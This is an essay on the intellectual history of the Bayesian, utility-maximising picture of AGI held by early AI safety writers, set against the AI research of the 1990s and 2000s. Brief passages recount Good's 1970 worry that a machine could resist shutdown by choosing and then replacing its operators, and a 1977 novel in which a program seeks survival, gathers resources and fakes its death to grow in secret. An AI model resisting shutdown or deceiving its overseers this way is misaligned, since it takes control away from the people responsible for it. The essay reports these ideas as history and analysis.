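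Reinforcement learning is a closer relative of the rational agent. It uses the MDP of the planning researchers, but the agent doesn't know the probabilities T(s, a, s′) and, in the most popular version, never tries to learn them. It keeps an estimate Q(s, a) of how much reward will follow from taking action a in state s, and after each step it corrects the estimate:

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α × [ r + γ × max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a) ]

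Here r is the reward the agent has just received, s′ is the state it has reached, the maximum is over the actions a′ available there, and α sets the size of the correction. If the old estimate was 2, the reward is 1, the best estimate in the new state is 4, γ is 0.9 and α is 0.1, the agent has evidence for a value of 1 + 0.9 × 4 = 4.6. It therefore moves its estimate from 2 to 2.26. Such an agent tries to maximize expected reward but has no beliefs about how the world works. For many years the method had little prestige. Pedro Domingos, a machine-learning researcher, told Hao that people who trained programs on labelled examples "would make fun of" those who worked on it.

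Rodney Brooks, who shared the Computers and Thought Award in 1991, rejected even internal models of the world. His robots ran simple behaviours side by side, such as avoiding obstacles and wandering, and each behaviour connected sensors directly to motors. Brooks held that a robot could use the world itself as its model, and nothing in his robots corresponded to a belief state.

Neural networks were in the weakest position. *Best Practices for Convolutional Neural Networks Applied to Visual Document Analysis* (2003), by Simard, Steinkraus and Platt, reports that in 2000 the organisers of NIPS found that "neural networks" in a paper's title was correlated with rejection, while "Bayesian networks" and "support vector machines" were correlated with acceptance. Simard and his colleagues worked on neural networks themselves, but the observation was the organisers'. The correlation does not show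 whether reviewers were prejudiced or the papers were worse. Simard and his colleagues' network misread 0.4% of a standard set of handwritten digits, the best result they knew of, compared with 0.6% for the best support vector machine. They blamed the neglect of neural networks on a belief that training one took "arcane black magic".

The first premise of the extrapolation claim, that mainstream AI held this view of intelligence, is therefore only partly true. Around 2000, probability was the leading approach to reasoning under uncertainty, and the label "Bayesian" did not count against a paper. But probability was one of several approaches to learning, and much of the best work on planning, games and robots did not use it. A forecaster who pictured AGI as a Bayesian agent was drawing on one respected school among several.

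### Minsky against a single theory

Some of the opposition came from people who doubted that intelligence had any neat theory. Minsky (1990), in *Logical vs. Analogical or Symbolic vs. Connectionist or Neat vs. Scruffy*, argued that AI researchers wanted to explain the mind as physicists explain matter, from as few assumptions as possible. He thought biology was a better model, because evolution had produced a brain with thousands of specialised parts. Someone who hears "Mary gave Jack the book" may picture the scene, faintly feel the act of giving, and guess at Mary's motives, all at the same time and each in a different form. Because each form of knowledge works where another fails, Minsky wanted systems that combine many forms, with managers that switch between them.

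Minsky's targets were logic and neural networks. He listed eleven ways of representing knowledge, from rules to natural language, and none was probabilistic, although Pearl's book had been out for two years. Evidently a founder of the field could still survey it without mentioning the Bayesians. His argument still applies to them with some force, since Cheeseman's claim that probability is all one needs is the kind of unified theory Minsky distrusted.

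Dissent also came from inside the Uncertainty in AI conference. In *Uncertain Inferences and Uncertain Conclusions*, a paper from the 1990s, Kyburg (2013) accepts that a reasoner could in principle put all uncertainty into the premises of an argument, so that the conclusion follows from them with certainty. He objects that people do not reason this way and that reasoning this way takes a lot of computation. A doctor who is 97% sure that a patient has measles usually accepts the diagnosis and reasons from there, without carrying the 3% doubt through every later step.

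Bayesians have a good answer to both men: the theory sets a standard for what a machine does and leaves its internal design open. Under Russell and Subramanian's bounded optimality, the best program for a given computer can be as untidy as Minsky liked, and can take the doctor's shortcut whenever that saves enough time. But if the best program may be a collection of special tricks, the theory no longer predicts what an intelligent machine will look like inside.

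### Pearl, the half-Bayesian

The most surprising critic was Pearl. In a 2001 paper, whose opening is reprinted in the blog post *Beyond Bayes causality vs correlation* (2010), he writes that he became a Bayesian in 1971 after reading Savage, who had extended von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem. This is good evidence for the common-source claim, because it traces Bayesian networks to the decision theory of the previous generation. Pearl had three reasons: it is silly to ignore what we already know, probability is a natural language for that knowledge, and the effect of errors in our starting beliefs disappears as data accumulate. Thirty years later he still accepted the first reason, doubted the second, thought the third false in general, and called himself "only a half-Bayesian".

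He had come to think that people's knowledge is mostly about causes, and that probability cannot express it. The fact that mud does not cause rain, for example, cannot be translated into a statement about how often mud and rain occur together. This also explains why more data need not correct errors in the prior. Data on rain and wet grass alone cannot show which causes the other, so the odds between the two possibilities stay exactly as they were in the prior, however much data is collected.

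Lattimore and Rohde (2019), in *Replacing the do-calculus with Bayes rule*, use an example that shows what is at stake. It covers 850 patients who received one of two treatments. Suppose that the two groups in their data are mild and severe cases, and count the patients who recovered:

| | Treatment A | Treatment B |
|---|---|---|
| Mild | 200 of 250 (80%) | 36 of 40 (90%) |
| Severe | 50 of 200 (25%) | 180 of 360 (50%) |
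| All | 250 of 450 (56%) | 216 of 400 (54%) |

B does better in each group but worse overall because doctors gave it mostly to severe cases. To predict what would happen if everyone received the same treatment, we should weight each group by its share of all 850 patients, which gives 44% for A and 64% for B. But if the groups are based on something the treatment changes, such as blood pressure a week later, we should use the bottom row, where A is slightly better. The same table can therefore support opposite decisions, and we need to know what causes what to choose between them. Pearl writes P(y | do(x)) for the probability of y if someone *makes* x happen, to distinguish it from P(y | x), the probability of y when we merely see x. He devised a set of rules, the do-calculus, for getting from one to the other.

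Many Bayesians did not see the need for a separate treatment of causality. In *CAUSALITY*, an online discussion of Pearl's book of that name, Lindley (2000) maintained that a decision maker needs only joint probabilities and utilities. Pearl replied with an old philosophers' joke that, if seeing and doing were the same, patients should stay away from the doctor, because people who visit doctors are more likely to be seriously ill. Lindley accepted much of Pearl's point about decisions but did not see how causality "completely resolves the issue".

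Lattimore and Rohde give a fuller reply. They draw the network twice, once for the patients in the records and once for a future patient whose treatment somebody chooses. The two copies share every probability table except the one for how patients get their treatment. Ordinary Bayesian updating predicts recovery rates of 44% and 63%, almost exactly Pearl's answer, and the small difference comes from the prior. A companion note, *Causal inference with Bayes rule* (2019), concludes that both methods give the same solutions. Lattimore and Rohde acknowledge that Pearl's diagrams are simpler and that some results on hidden causes came from his method first.

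So probability theory can represent causal knowledge, if somebody supplies it. The causal assumption is the choice of which tables the two copies share, and no amount of data on past patients can determine that choice. Pearl's complaint is therefore a stronger objection to the idea that probability is a complete language for knowledge than to the rational agent. In an MDP, T(s, a, s′) is already the probability of s′ if the agent *does* a, so the planning researchers' models distinguished seeing from doing from the start.

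### What the researchers expected

Even the researchers who saw intelligence as belief plus expected utility rarely said when, or whether, this approach would lead to AGI. Muehlhauser (2016) found that few experts after about 1973 discussed human-level AI as a medium-term prospect, in part because they remembered how badly the field's early predictions had failed. The AI boom of the early 1980s was about commercial expert systems. Muehlhauser knew of no survey of experts on the question between 1972 and 2005, which covers almost the whole rise of Bayesian networks. Only three of the 65 published forecasts in one collection date from 1971 to 1992, and all three were extrapolated from the growth of computing power. Another 18 came from a close group of 1990s futurists that included Yudkowsky. Muehlhauser had run Yudkowsky's institute, whose contractors assembled the collection, and he warns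 that they may have found mostly forecasts by people they already knew.

The best evidence of what leading researchers thought comes from a panel that Horvitz set up in 2008 as president of the AAAI. AAAI asked it to consider, among other things, the prospect that machines would match or surpass human intelligence. AAAI's *Asilomar Meeting on Long-Term AI Futures* lists 25 members, including Boutilier and Dean, who had surveyed decision-theoretic planning; Cooper, who had proved exact inference in Bayesian networks NP-hard; and Ng. Selman, who came from the logical side of the field, chaired the panel with Horvitz. After months of email and telephone calls, the members met in February 2009 at Asilomar in California, where biologists had debated the dangers of genetic engineering in 1975.

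Horvitz and Selman (2009), in *AAAI Presidential Panel on Long-Term AI Futures*, report "overall skepticism" about an intelligence explosion, a coming singularity and any large-scale loss of control. The group that examined these ideas wanted scientists to tell the public how unlikely such outcomes were. Its members still saw value in research on understanding and verifying the behaviour of complex systems, and some wanted a better definition of "intelligence explosion" so that researchers could judge how likely its different forms were. Other members worried about nearer problems: malicious software that learns about its victims, liability when an autonomous system does harm, and machines that imitate feelings they do not have.

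Horvitz and Selman mention a rationale for the scientists' "overall comfort" but do not explain it. They come closest when they remark that AI researchers themselves found progress somewhat disappointing. They trace the worries to lay people, science fiction and futurists such as Ray Kurzweil, and do not discuss Omohundro's argument, which involves no claim about the speed of AI progress. The panel is strong evidence of what eminent researchers expected in 2009, but a weak reply to the safety writers.

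Omohundro had given his lecture eleven months before the meeting. He and the panel's Bayesians accepted the same account of rational choice but had opposite feelings about it. This was possible because the theory defines the best action, given beliefs and utilities, but doesn't predict how soon anyone can build a machine that finds that action in the open world, or how many actions that machine will have to choose from. Omohundro asked what a very capable maximiser would do. The panel's members had spent years with maximisers that struggled in a corridor, and probably had that kind in mind.

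Selman recalls in the slides *Intelligence Explosion* that in 2008 and 2009 the warnings came from outside AI and seemed alarmist, perhaps "over-hyped". Five years later, he says, a good fraction of researchers felt differently, mainly because machine perception had finally begun to work. In *One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence*, Horvitz (2014) traces a much longer project to follow the effects of AI on society back to the same panel.

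### After 2012

Neural networks had begun to make perception work. In the 2012 ImageNet contest, in which programs label photographs, Geoffrey Hinton and his colleagues at the University of Toronto cut the error rate to about 15%, compared with 26% for the next best team. Their network learned which features of an image mattered, so nobody had to name the variables first, as Nathwani had done for Pathfinder. Domingos told Hao that anyone who had predicted in 2011 that deep learning would soon be front-page news would have seemed to be "smoking something really strong".

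In Hao's count, neural networks then overtook every rival method, including support vector machines and Bayesian networks. Reinforcement learning also rose after DeepMind's AlphaGo beat a professional Go player in October 2015, and it renewed interest in the MDP, with a neural network in place of the table of values. The Turing Award for 2018, seven years after Pearl's, went to Hinton, Yann LeCun and Yoshua Bengio for deep learning.

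Because a different technique had dominated each decade, Hao suggested in 2019 that the era of deep learning might soon end, but it has not.

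## Where the early safety writers got their Bayesian ideas

Around 2000, Bayesian networks were close to the height of their prestige in AI. If the safety writers learned to see intelligence as belief plus expected utility from the research of their day, their earliest designs should show its influence. Yudkowsky wrote two long designs, in 2001 and 2002. They are better evidence than his later memories because he wrote them before he had a reputation as a Bayesian to explain.

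### Friendly AI in 2001

"Friendly AI" was Yudkowsky's name for an AI that benefits people and does not harm them, however intelligent it becomes. Yudkowsky (2001) set out how its goals should work in *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*, which is almost 280 pages long. The AI has one ultimate goal, Friendliness, and finds anything else desirable only to the extent that it predicts the thing will lead to Friendliness. A programmer who wants the AI to spend its time improving itself should therefore explain to it that a more capable Friendly AI will be able to help people more, instead of giving it self-improvement as a second goal.

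The AI uses Bayes's rule to decide whether to believe such explanations. Suppose that a young AI gives a probability of 10% to the idea that curiosity leads to discoveries, and a programmer types that it does. The AI expects a programmer to say this 90% of the time if it is true, and one time in 10,000 if it is false. Out of 100,000 possible worlds, the programmer makes the statement in 9,000 where it is true and 9 where it is false, so the AI's probability rises from 10% to 99.9%. If the programmer says nothing, the probability falls to under 5%, because programmers tend to mention useful things.

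The size of the jump depends on the assumed error rate of one in 10,000. If the AI thought programmers made this mistake once in a hundred times, a single statement would raise its confidence only to 91%. Yudkowsky therefore told programmers never to exaggerate. If they call statements 99% certain and one in five turns out to be false, the AI will learn to treat "99%" as 80%.

He also had the AI calculate expected utility, though he called it "desirability". In his example, an AI wants a loud noise and has a camera, a microphone and a computer monitor in a dark room. During a thunderstorm it notices that noise follows flashes of light, and it knows that the monitor can produce a flash. It is 80% confident that flashes cause noise, and 95% of the flashes so far have come before a noise, so it puts the chance of success at 76%. With a desirability of 100 for the noise, the sum is:

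- flash the monitor: 76, plus 0.19 in case the flash does not work but lightning happens to strike, minus 1 for the cost of flashing, which makes 75.19
- do nothing: 0.95, since lightning may strike anyway

In Yudkowsky's example, an AI flashes a monitor to produce a noise, but no noise follows, because lightning had caused both the light and the noise it had observed earlier. He argued that desirability should pass from a result to its causes, and never to things that merely tend to come before it. Pearl was making the same distinction between seeing and doing in those years.

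This is quite close to an influence diagram, so Yudkowsky's early work did have some decision theory in it. But little in it points to AI research as the source. He told readers that his underlying theory of intelligence was not "classical AI", neural networks or agent-based AI, and that people who knew those fields better than cognitive science might need to read his introduction to it first. He explained Bayes's rule with a question about a cancer test that most people, including doctors, get wrong. Psychologists of judgement had made this kind of question famous. His reference list, which his institute later revised, includes Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman, the leading researchers in that field, as well as evolutionary psychologists and several science-fiction novels, but not Pearl, Jaynes, or Russell and Norvig. The list is only suggestive, because people do not always cite what taught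 them.

He was also tentative about the mathematics. He admitted that he had made up the numbers in the curiosity example, and added that it might not be a good idea to use numerical probabilities at all. When he circulated a draft in April 2001, with the message *"Friendly AI" appears at last!*, he listed "Bayesian programmer-affirmed supergoals" among many attractions, including ethical injunctions, human psychology and directed evolution.

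### A mind with many parts

The next year, Yudkowsky (2002) moved further from the Bayesian picture, arguing in *Levels of Organization in General Intelligence* that intelligence does not come from any simple principle. He blamed AI's past failures on "physics envy", the hope that one discovery, such as logic, parallel processing or fuzziness, would explain the whole mind. Minsky had made much the same complaint in 1990. Yudkowsky compared the parts of a mind to the organs of a body, arguing that a mind missing one of its main parts would fail completely, as a person without a heart does, rather than become slightly less efficient.

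Yudkowsky divided the mind into five levels, from program code (or neurons) through the senses, concepts and thoughts to deliberation, and took his evidence mostly from studies of humans. In the announcement *Singularity Institute releases 'Levels of Organization'*, he said he wanted to connect the theory with neuroscience, cognitive psychology and evolutionary theory.

His treatment of belief was far from Pearl's. He wrote that beliefs come from generalising over experience and from reasoning with earlier beliefs. He imagined an AI that has come to believe that all red billiard balls are gigantic. If the AI is unsure of this, he argued, it should also be unsure of any conclusion it draws from it about a particular red ball. He did not say how unsure it should be, or what should happen when another belief supports the opposite conclusion. MYCIN's certainty factors had handled these problems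 badly, and Bayesian networks had solved them for many cases by 1988.

He was more orthodox about goals. He gave the "classical" rule that an event is worth its own utility plus the expected utility of the later events it leads to. He expected readers to see this as another oversimplification from old-fashioned AI, but said that "for once" he would defend it. So in 2002 he already accepted expected utility as the standard for goals, but he described belief formation as a collection of many processes.

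In this paper Yudkowsky cited two of Pearl's works on causation, from 1996 and 2000. In an endnote he wrote that he believed Pearl was trying to capture the distinction he had just drawn between a cause of something and a mere sign of it. Pearl represents an action by "surgery" on the network, cutting every arrow that leads into the variable the agent now controls. When the AI in the dark room flashes its monitor, the light no longer depends on the lightning, so it is no longer evidence of thunder. This is the clearest sign of mainstream AI research in either design, and Yudkowsky used it to confirm an idea he had already put forward in 2001 without Pearl's work.

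### What Yudkowsky remembered

Within two years he was describing his subject differently. In 2004 he said that "Artificial Intelligence" was a misleading name for what he had in mind and that "Really Powerful Optimization Process" would be more accurate. By 2008 he was writing that programmers who wanted an AI to discover the orbits of the planets would need to know the mathematics of Bayesian probability but not Newton's mechanics. That autumn he published several essays about how his mind had changed.

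Yudkowsky (2008), in *My Naturalistic Awakening*, recalls that after he put the 2002 paper online, a reader named Emil Gilliam pointed out that his AI design looked very much like his theory of the human mind. Yudkowsky replied that a completely alien design would be too hard for human engineers to understand while they were building it. He changed his view while working on a science-fiction story about a physical device that makes a chosen outcome happen by constraining the events that lead up to it. He grouped the device with human intelligence and natural selection as optimisation processes, which all steer the future but have little else in common. He came to picture an AI as a model that links possible actions to outcomes, with a utility function over the outcomes.

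Russell and Norvig's students had met this machine in the second chapter of their textbook, as the utility-based agent. One of the essay's commenters did not see "what the big deal is" and attributed this to having always thought about AI in equations and algorithms. If Yudkowsky had learned AI in a university course, he would probably not have needed a science-fiction story to arrive at the same picture. The story is therefore good evidence that he did not simply copy the picture from the field, and also a sign that the picture was ordinary.

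*My Bayesian Enlightenment* describes how Yudkowsky came to his view of probability. He first heard the word "Bayesian" in an argument over a puzzle in which a mathematician says, "I have two children, and at least one of them is a boy," and the listener has to work out how likely it is that both are boys. A quarter of two-child families have two boys, half have one of each and a quarter have two girls, so leaving out the families with two girls gives 1/3. Yudkowsky objected that a mother of a boy and a girl might just as well have mentioned the girl. If only half of these mothers mention the boy, a quarter of families have two boys and another quarter have one of each, so the answer is 1/2. Someone told him that this was the Bayesian answer, and that orthodox statisticians would not try to guess what the mathematician might have said. He was astonished that any statistics could be non-Bayesian.

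Yudkowsky first took sides in a dispute older than AI, between Bayesians and frequentist statisticians, who define probability as a long-run frequency. Pearl and Cheeseman, by contrast, were mostly arguing with people who preferred certainty factors, fuzzy logic or ordinary logic.

Then he discovered Tversky and Kahneman's research on how people misjudge probabilities, through a web page about behavioural economics. Some of the results surprised him so much that he wrote to ask whether the experiments were real, and he received a scan of a 1973 paper. Later he declined to read a book on the subject because it was not online, and Gilliam, annoyed, bought it for him. The psychologists judged people's reasoning against Bayes's rule and found that it fell short, and he says this moved his thinking forward, though not all the way.

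Yudkowsky says that Jaynes's *Probability Theory* "did the trick" of changing how he saw probability, from a useful tool to a set of laws. Jaynes built the book on Cox's theorem, so Yudkowsky relied on the same proof as the Bayesians in AI.

Before he read Pearl's 1988 book, Yudkowsky had been thinking about nonmonotonic logics, which allow a program to withdraw a conclusion when it learns something new. A program may infer that Tweety can fly because Tweety is a bird, then take this back on learning that Tweety is a penguin. Many AI researchers of the 1980s worked on such logics. Probability already handles this kind of revision, and reading Pearl showed him how much time he would otherwise have spent inventing special cases. He measures that time in "wasted careers". He owed a real debt to mainstream AI here, but if the essay has the order right, he had already accepted Jaynes when he read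 Pearl.

Yudkowsky's account may have the order wrong. He warns that he finds it hard to remember when things happened, and he does not know whether he read Jaynes before or after the day he decided that his old plans were dangerous. People who were there had already corrected one of his recollections. Part of his account also fits badly with the documents. He says that before Jaynes he thought of Bayes's rule as a tool, but in 2001 he had already called it "the ultimate link between all sensory data and all world-model content". He seems to have made this strong claim early but done little with it. In the same year he wrote that numerical probabilities might be a bad idea, and a year later he was explaining the mind as five levels of specialised parts. After 2002 he kept the claim about Bayes's rule and dropped these other ideas.

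There is no sign in either the recollection or the documents, though, that a course, a textbook or a research group in AI taught him to see intelligence as probability plus utility.

### Omohundro

Omohundro had worked in the field himself. In 1987 he published a long paper on how to reproduce the behaviour of neural networks with faster, more conventional algorithms. In the early 1990s, at the International Computer Science Institute in Berkeley, he and Andreas Stolcke, a doctoral student, developed a method called Bayesian model merging.

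The method learns the structure of a sequence, such as a sentence or a spoken word, from examples. Suppose the program has seen two strings, "ab" and "abab". It starts with a model that produces only these strings, each half the time, so the probability of the data is 1/2 × 1/2 = 0.25. It then tries merging parts of the model. If it merges all the a's and all the b's, the new model produces an "a", then a "b", and then either stops (two times in three) or starts again (one time in three). The probability of "ab" is now 2/3 and that of "abab" is 2/9, so the probability of the data drops to 0.148. The merged model fits the examples less well, but it is simpler, and the prior gives simpler models a higher probability. If the prior makes it more than about 1.7 times as probable as the original, it is still the more probable model once the data are taken into account by Bayes's rule. It is also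 more general, because it can produce "ababab", which was not among the examples.

Cooper and Herskovits's score for Bayesian networks makes the same kind of trade between fit and simplicity. So the extrapolation claim's premise holds for Omohundro but not for Yudkowsky, because Omohundro knew Bayesian learning from using it in his own research while it was spreading through AI. However, his 2008 argument about AI drives uses little of it, since the argument rests on preferences and utility. He also had more experience than the other two with the variety of methods a learning program can use, which may be why he did not mind which of them a powerful AI started from.

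### Bostrom

Bostrom learned probability from philosophers. He studied philosophy, mathematics and logic in Sweden, took a master's degree in computational neuroscience in London, and wrote his doctoral thesis at the London School of Economics on how to reason from evidence when an observer's existence affects what they can observe.

In a standard example, an urn contains either ten numbered balls or a million, with equal probability. Someone draws ball number 7. The chance of this was one in ten if the urn was small and one in a million if it was large, so the odds are now 100,000 to 1 that it is small. Some philosophers have applied the same reasoning to people, numbered in order of birth. They argue that if humanity were going to spread through the galaxy and last for millions of years, it would be surprising to find oneself among the first hundred billion or so people, so this is evidence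 that humanity will die out early. Bostrom's thesis examines when such arguments are valid, so he was using Bayes's rule to think about human extinction independently of AI.

Bostrom's early forecast of AI, *How Long before Superintelligence?* (1998), did not feature a Bayesian agent either. He mostly discussed when computers would match the brain's processing power, and he thought researchers could get the software by finding out how the brain's neurons learn and copying it. Anyone who had read only this essay would have expected something like a neural network. The perfect Bayesian agent comes later, in *Superintelligence*. RationalWiki's *Eliezer Yudkowsky* points out that Bostrom credits Yudkowsky in that book's acknowledgements and quotes him in the text. Some of this idea of the agent therefore probably came from Yudkowsky, but we can't tell which part from an acknowledgement, and Bostrom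 had been a Bayesian for years by then.

### Good

I. J. Good, who had worked with Alan Turing on breaking German codes during the Second World War, belongs to both histories. In 1987 Heckerman, Horvitz and Cooper drove from a conference in Washington to Virginia to see him. They had just read *Good Thinking*, a collection of his work on probability, and were amazed that someone who had started decades earlier and outside AI thought so much as they did. They talked from lunch until dinner about Bayesian probability, graphical models, decision theory, the brain and the universe. Heckerman names Good among the people who developed the diagrams that became Bayesian networks, work that goes back to the geneticist Sewall Wright in 1921.

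Good also raised the safety writers' concerns decades before they did. *AI Risk & Opportunity* (lukeprog 2012), a timeline Muehlhauser published under his online name, quotes a 1959 paper in which Good predicts an "explosion" once a machine can design a better machine. He thought the result might be a utopia or the extermination of the human race, and that the important thing would be to give the machines the aim of serving people. In 1970 he argued that nobody should count on switching such a machine off, because it could recommend its own operators, choose older men who would not worry about losing their jobs, and later replace them with robots. People would therefore have to watch its "motivation". He wanted an association to study the problem and hoped the safeguards would be thoroughly discussed by 1980.

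These passages make the case for danger in ordinary language, without Bayes's rule or a utility function. Good also did not expect the machine to be a Bayesian reasoner of the kind Yudkowsky later described. His 1959 paper is titled *Speculations on perceptrons and other automata* (perceptrons were an early type of neural network), and in 1965 he thought the first ultraintelligent machine would probably contain a vast amount of artificial neural circuitry.

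Good is therefore strong evidence for the common-source claim about probability, since the Stanford students recognised their own ideas in his. He is much weaker evidence that Bayesian convictions lead people to expect a Bayesian AGI. Those convictions also don't determine whether people worry about AGI. Twenty-two years after that dinner, Horvitz chaired the panel that reported overall scepticism about Good's intelligence explosion. Yudkowsky, who never studied or worked in an AI department, credits Good with the idea in his Scientific American interview and built an institute around it.

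### Explanations from community and ideology

Critics have tended to trace these ideas to the people around Yudkowsky. RationalWiki treats the Bayesian AGI as a peculiarity that LessWrong adopted from him. In 2024, Timnit Gebru and Émile Torres argued more broadly that the whole pursuit of AGI comes from a bundle of overlapping ideologies, including transhumanism, Extropianism and rationalism, with roots in the eugenics movement of the early twentieth century.

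A community certainly existed before the blogs. The Extropians mailing list, for people who hoped that technology would radically extend and improve human life, opened in 1991. According to Luke Muehlhauser, who posts as lukeprog, its members had hundreds of discussions of ideas that Bostrom, Yudkowsky and others later developed in public. Much of the list's early archive was private, so outsiders cannot easily check who thought of what. Some of the ideas are older than the list. Muehlhauser's timeline includes *The Adolescence of P1*, a 1977 novel in which a self-improving program comes to seek its own survival and more resources, and fakes its death so that it can grow in secret. Muehlhauser labels old stories with the safety writers' later terms, which makes them look more like forerunners than they may have been. Even so, a novelist had imagined most of what Omohundro's chess robot does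 thirty years before Omohundro derived it.

Community and culture, then, are a quite plausible explanation for the fears about AGI, but less so for the Bayesian design. Yudkowsky belonged to the Extropian community when he announced *Creating Friendly AI* on its mailing list, but the AI he described there was a mixture of many things, as was the one he described in 2002. He turned to Bayes later and, by his own account, because of books by a physicist and a computer scientist.

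People with similar hopes for the Singularity also disagreed about how AI would work. Kurzweil, the most famous of them, expected engineers to succeed by studying and copying the brain. John Horgan, who interviewed Yudkowsky for Scientific American, had once assumed that Yudkowsky was Kurzweil's disciple. Yudkowsky told him that he did not expect the first strong AIs to come from neuroscience, just as the first aeroplanes did not look like birds. If the same ideology was compatible with both forecasts, it cannot explain why Yudkowsky chose his. Gebru and Torres mainly discuss why people want AGI and who would pay for it, and their argument does not need to explain that choice.

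The critics have a stronger case about what happened next. In 2008 a commenter called Roko complained under *My Naturalistic Awakening* that most of the "singularity community" seemed to have followed Yudkowsky in treating minds as optimisation processes. Roko saw no evidence that a self-rewriting mind will become an optimisation process, and thought that people should not build a utility maximiser just because the mathematics is simple. Yudkowsky replied that "the insight is the insight", though he said that he did not regard humans as expected utility maximisers and that some problems in Friendly AI were hard to express in those terms.

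## Belief: from a modelling tool to a law of thought

The AGI that the early safety writers came to expect has three main features. Its beliefs are coherent probabilities, its goals form a separate utility function, and its makers understand the principles on which it works. AI researchers of the 1990s would have recognised the beliefs at once, since Pathfinder had probabilities too. But people who agreed that machines should reason with probabilities could mean very different things by it:

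- The *tool claim* is that probability is a good way to build a program whose variables a person has chosen. Heckerman's work on Pathfinder is a case for it.
- The *ideal claim* is that the beliefs of a perfectly rational agent would obey the rules of probability. Cox's theorem is one of the main arguments for it.
- The *law claim* is that anything that thinks well, whatever its builders had in mind, does so only to the extent that it approximates Bayesian updating. This was Yudkowsky's view.

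A programmer can accept the tool claim simply because Bayes's rule works for filtering spam, and a philosopher who accepts the ideal claim can still doubt that any useful program should calculate probabilities.

### Jaynes's robot

Jaynes, the physicist whose book Yudkowsky found decisive, held a strong form of the ideal claim. His *Probability Theory*, published in 2003, five years after his death, asks the reader to design the brain of an imaginary robot. The robot must give every statement a degree of plausibility, use all the evidence it has, and reach the same answer by every valid route. By Cox's theorem, it must then use probability. Jaynes used the robot to discuss good reasoning without arguing about how people actually think, not to forecast a real machine. Still, readers who came to AI from his book already had a machine with perfect beliefs in mind.

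Yudkowsky's essay *Beautiful Probability* retells an example that Jaynes used against orthodox statistics. Two researchers test the same treatment. One planned to treat exactly 100 patients, and the other planned to continue until the cure rate was definitely above 60%. Both happen to stop at 100 patients with 70 cures. A standard significance test calculates how often a result at least this good would occur if the true rate were only 60%. For the first researcher, the probability is about 2.5%. For the second it is higher, because he would have stopped earlier if the results had been good enough, so the same data can be significant for one researcher and not for the other. If the second researcher had unlimited patients and continued until an ordinary significance test favoured the treatment, he would eventually succeed even if the true rate were 60%.

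A Bayesian instead compares how probable the data are under each hypothesis. The 70 cures and 30 failures are about 8.7 times as probable if the true cure rate is 70% as if it is 60%. The researcher's plan for stopping changes both probabilities by the same factor, which cancels out, so the two men should change their minds by the same amount. Yudkowsky concluded more generally that orthodox statisticians use a collection of tools that can contradict one another, while probability theory is a single system in which, as in arithmetic, two correct calculations cannot disagree.

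*Contra Yudkowsky's Ideal Bayesian* argues that the point about stopping is overstated. It adds that Bayesians of Jaynes's time used similar reasoning to argue that experimenters need not assign patients to treatments at random, which few would now defend. The objection about randomisation is good, but the stopping example holds up fairly well. If the true rate is 60%, a researcher who waits for odds of 8.7 to 1 in favour of 70% has less than a 12% chance of ever seeing them, whereas one who keeps sampling until a significance test rejects the true rate is certain to succeed eventually.

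### A belief that nobody calculated

Jaynes and the engineers were both discussing reasoners that deliberately use probabilities. The claim that probability is a law of thought also covers an accurate belief whose probability nobody worked out, and Yudkowsky illustrated this with one of Einstein's beliefs.

In 1919 Arthur Eddington led expeditions to observe a solar eclipse and test the general theory of relativity. When a journalist asked Einstein what he would do if the observations went against him, he replied that he would "feel sorry for the good Lord", because the theory was correct. In *Einstein's Arrogance*, also on Read the Sequences, Yudkowsky defends this answer by counting evidence in bits, each of which doubles the odds of a hypothesis. Picking out one hypothesis from 100 million takes about 27 bits, because 2 to the power of 27 is about 134 million. A test that gave only 20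 bits would leave about a hundred candidates, with no reason to think of the right one rather than the others. Yudkowsky argues that since Einstein thought of the right equations, he must already have had enough evidence to single them out, whether or not he could have listed it. It would be a strange coincidence if that evidence was just enough to find the theory but not enough to be nearly sure of it.

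This argument holds even if Einstein had never heard of Bayes. Yudkowsky extended it to every mental process that helps to find the truth and every AI method that works, and called the pattern they must share "Bayes-structure". He compared a mind that reached true beliefs without processing evidence to a wheel that turns for ever without a power supply. He also warned that knowing a process is Bayesian is of little use until someone has found out how it is Bayesian.

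The argument is sound up to a point, since a guesser who is reliably right must somehow be responding to the facts. But it treats Einstein as the only guesser. If a thousand physicists each back a different theory, one of them may be right with about ten bits less evidence than Yudkowsky's calculation requires, and we remember his confidence rather than the others'. *LLMs can't jump* (Zahavy, 2026) uses the same discovery to argue nearly the opposite. Zahavy, a researcher at Google DeepMind, holds that Einstein had little observational data and reached his axioms by an intuitive jump that cannot be explained as learning patterns from data.

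Yudkowsky could answer that some of the data were very precise. For example, *Technical Explanation of Technical Explanation* (Yudkowsky, 2005) reports that Newton's theory predicted that Mercury's orbit would turn by 5,557 seconds of arc per century, while astronomers had measured 5,600. Few simple theories would close that gap exactly. A prior that favours simple equations also reduces the number of bits required. This probably saves the argument, but makes it depend heavily on the prior, and nobody knows what Einstein's was.

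Beliefs that a mind did not get from its own experience raise a similar difficulty. Evolution could have given people some true beliefs about the world at birth, in which case no person ever updated on the evidence for them. A defender can reasonably answer that natural selection did the updating, since it makes genes that fit the environment more common, much as Bayes's rule raises the probability of hypotheses that fit the data. But if evolution counts as Bayesian, it is hard to describe a successful process that would not.

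### Engines and regressions

Yudkowsky uses an analogy with engines to answer the objection that real reasoners hardly ever do the Bayesian calculation. The French engineer Sadi Carnot described an ideal engine, and no real engine running between the same two temperatures can be more efficient than it. Nobody can put a Carnot engine in a car, but the laws of thermodynamics still apply to cars and explain how well their engines perform. In the same way, Yudkowsky says, an approximation works to the extent that it comes close to the exact Bayesian answer.

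He applied this to linear regression, the standard way to fit a straight line to data by minimising the squared errors. The method requires no prior, but it gives the line that a Bayesian would consider most probable if the errors follow a bell curve and the prior treats all lines alike. Many statisticians find that their predictions improve if they pull the slopes a little towards zero. Yudkowsky's explanation is that this corresponds to a bell-shaped prior centred on zero, so the improved method implicitly includes some background knowledge.

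His critic replies that no real prior gives ordinary regression exactly. A prior that treats all slopes alike would have to spread a total probability of 1 evenly over an infinite range, which is impossible. A very wide prior can come arbitrarily close, but then the Bayesian method is approximating the ordinary one. The critic prefers to explain ordinary regression without a prior, using a theorem that under certain conditions no other linear method that is right on average has a smaller spread of errors. He also thinks that statisticians usually find a method that works first and discover its Bayesian interpretation later, if at all.

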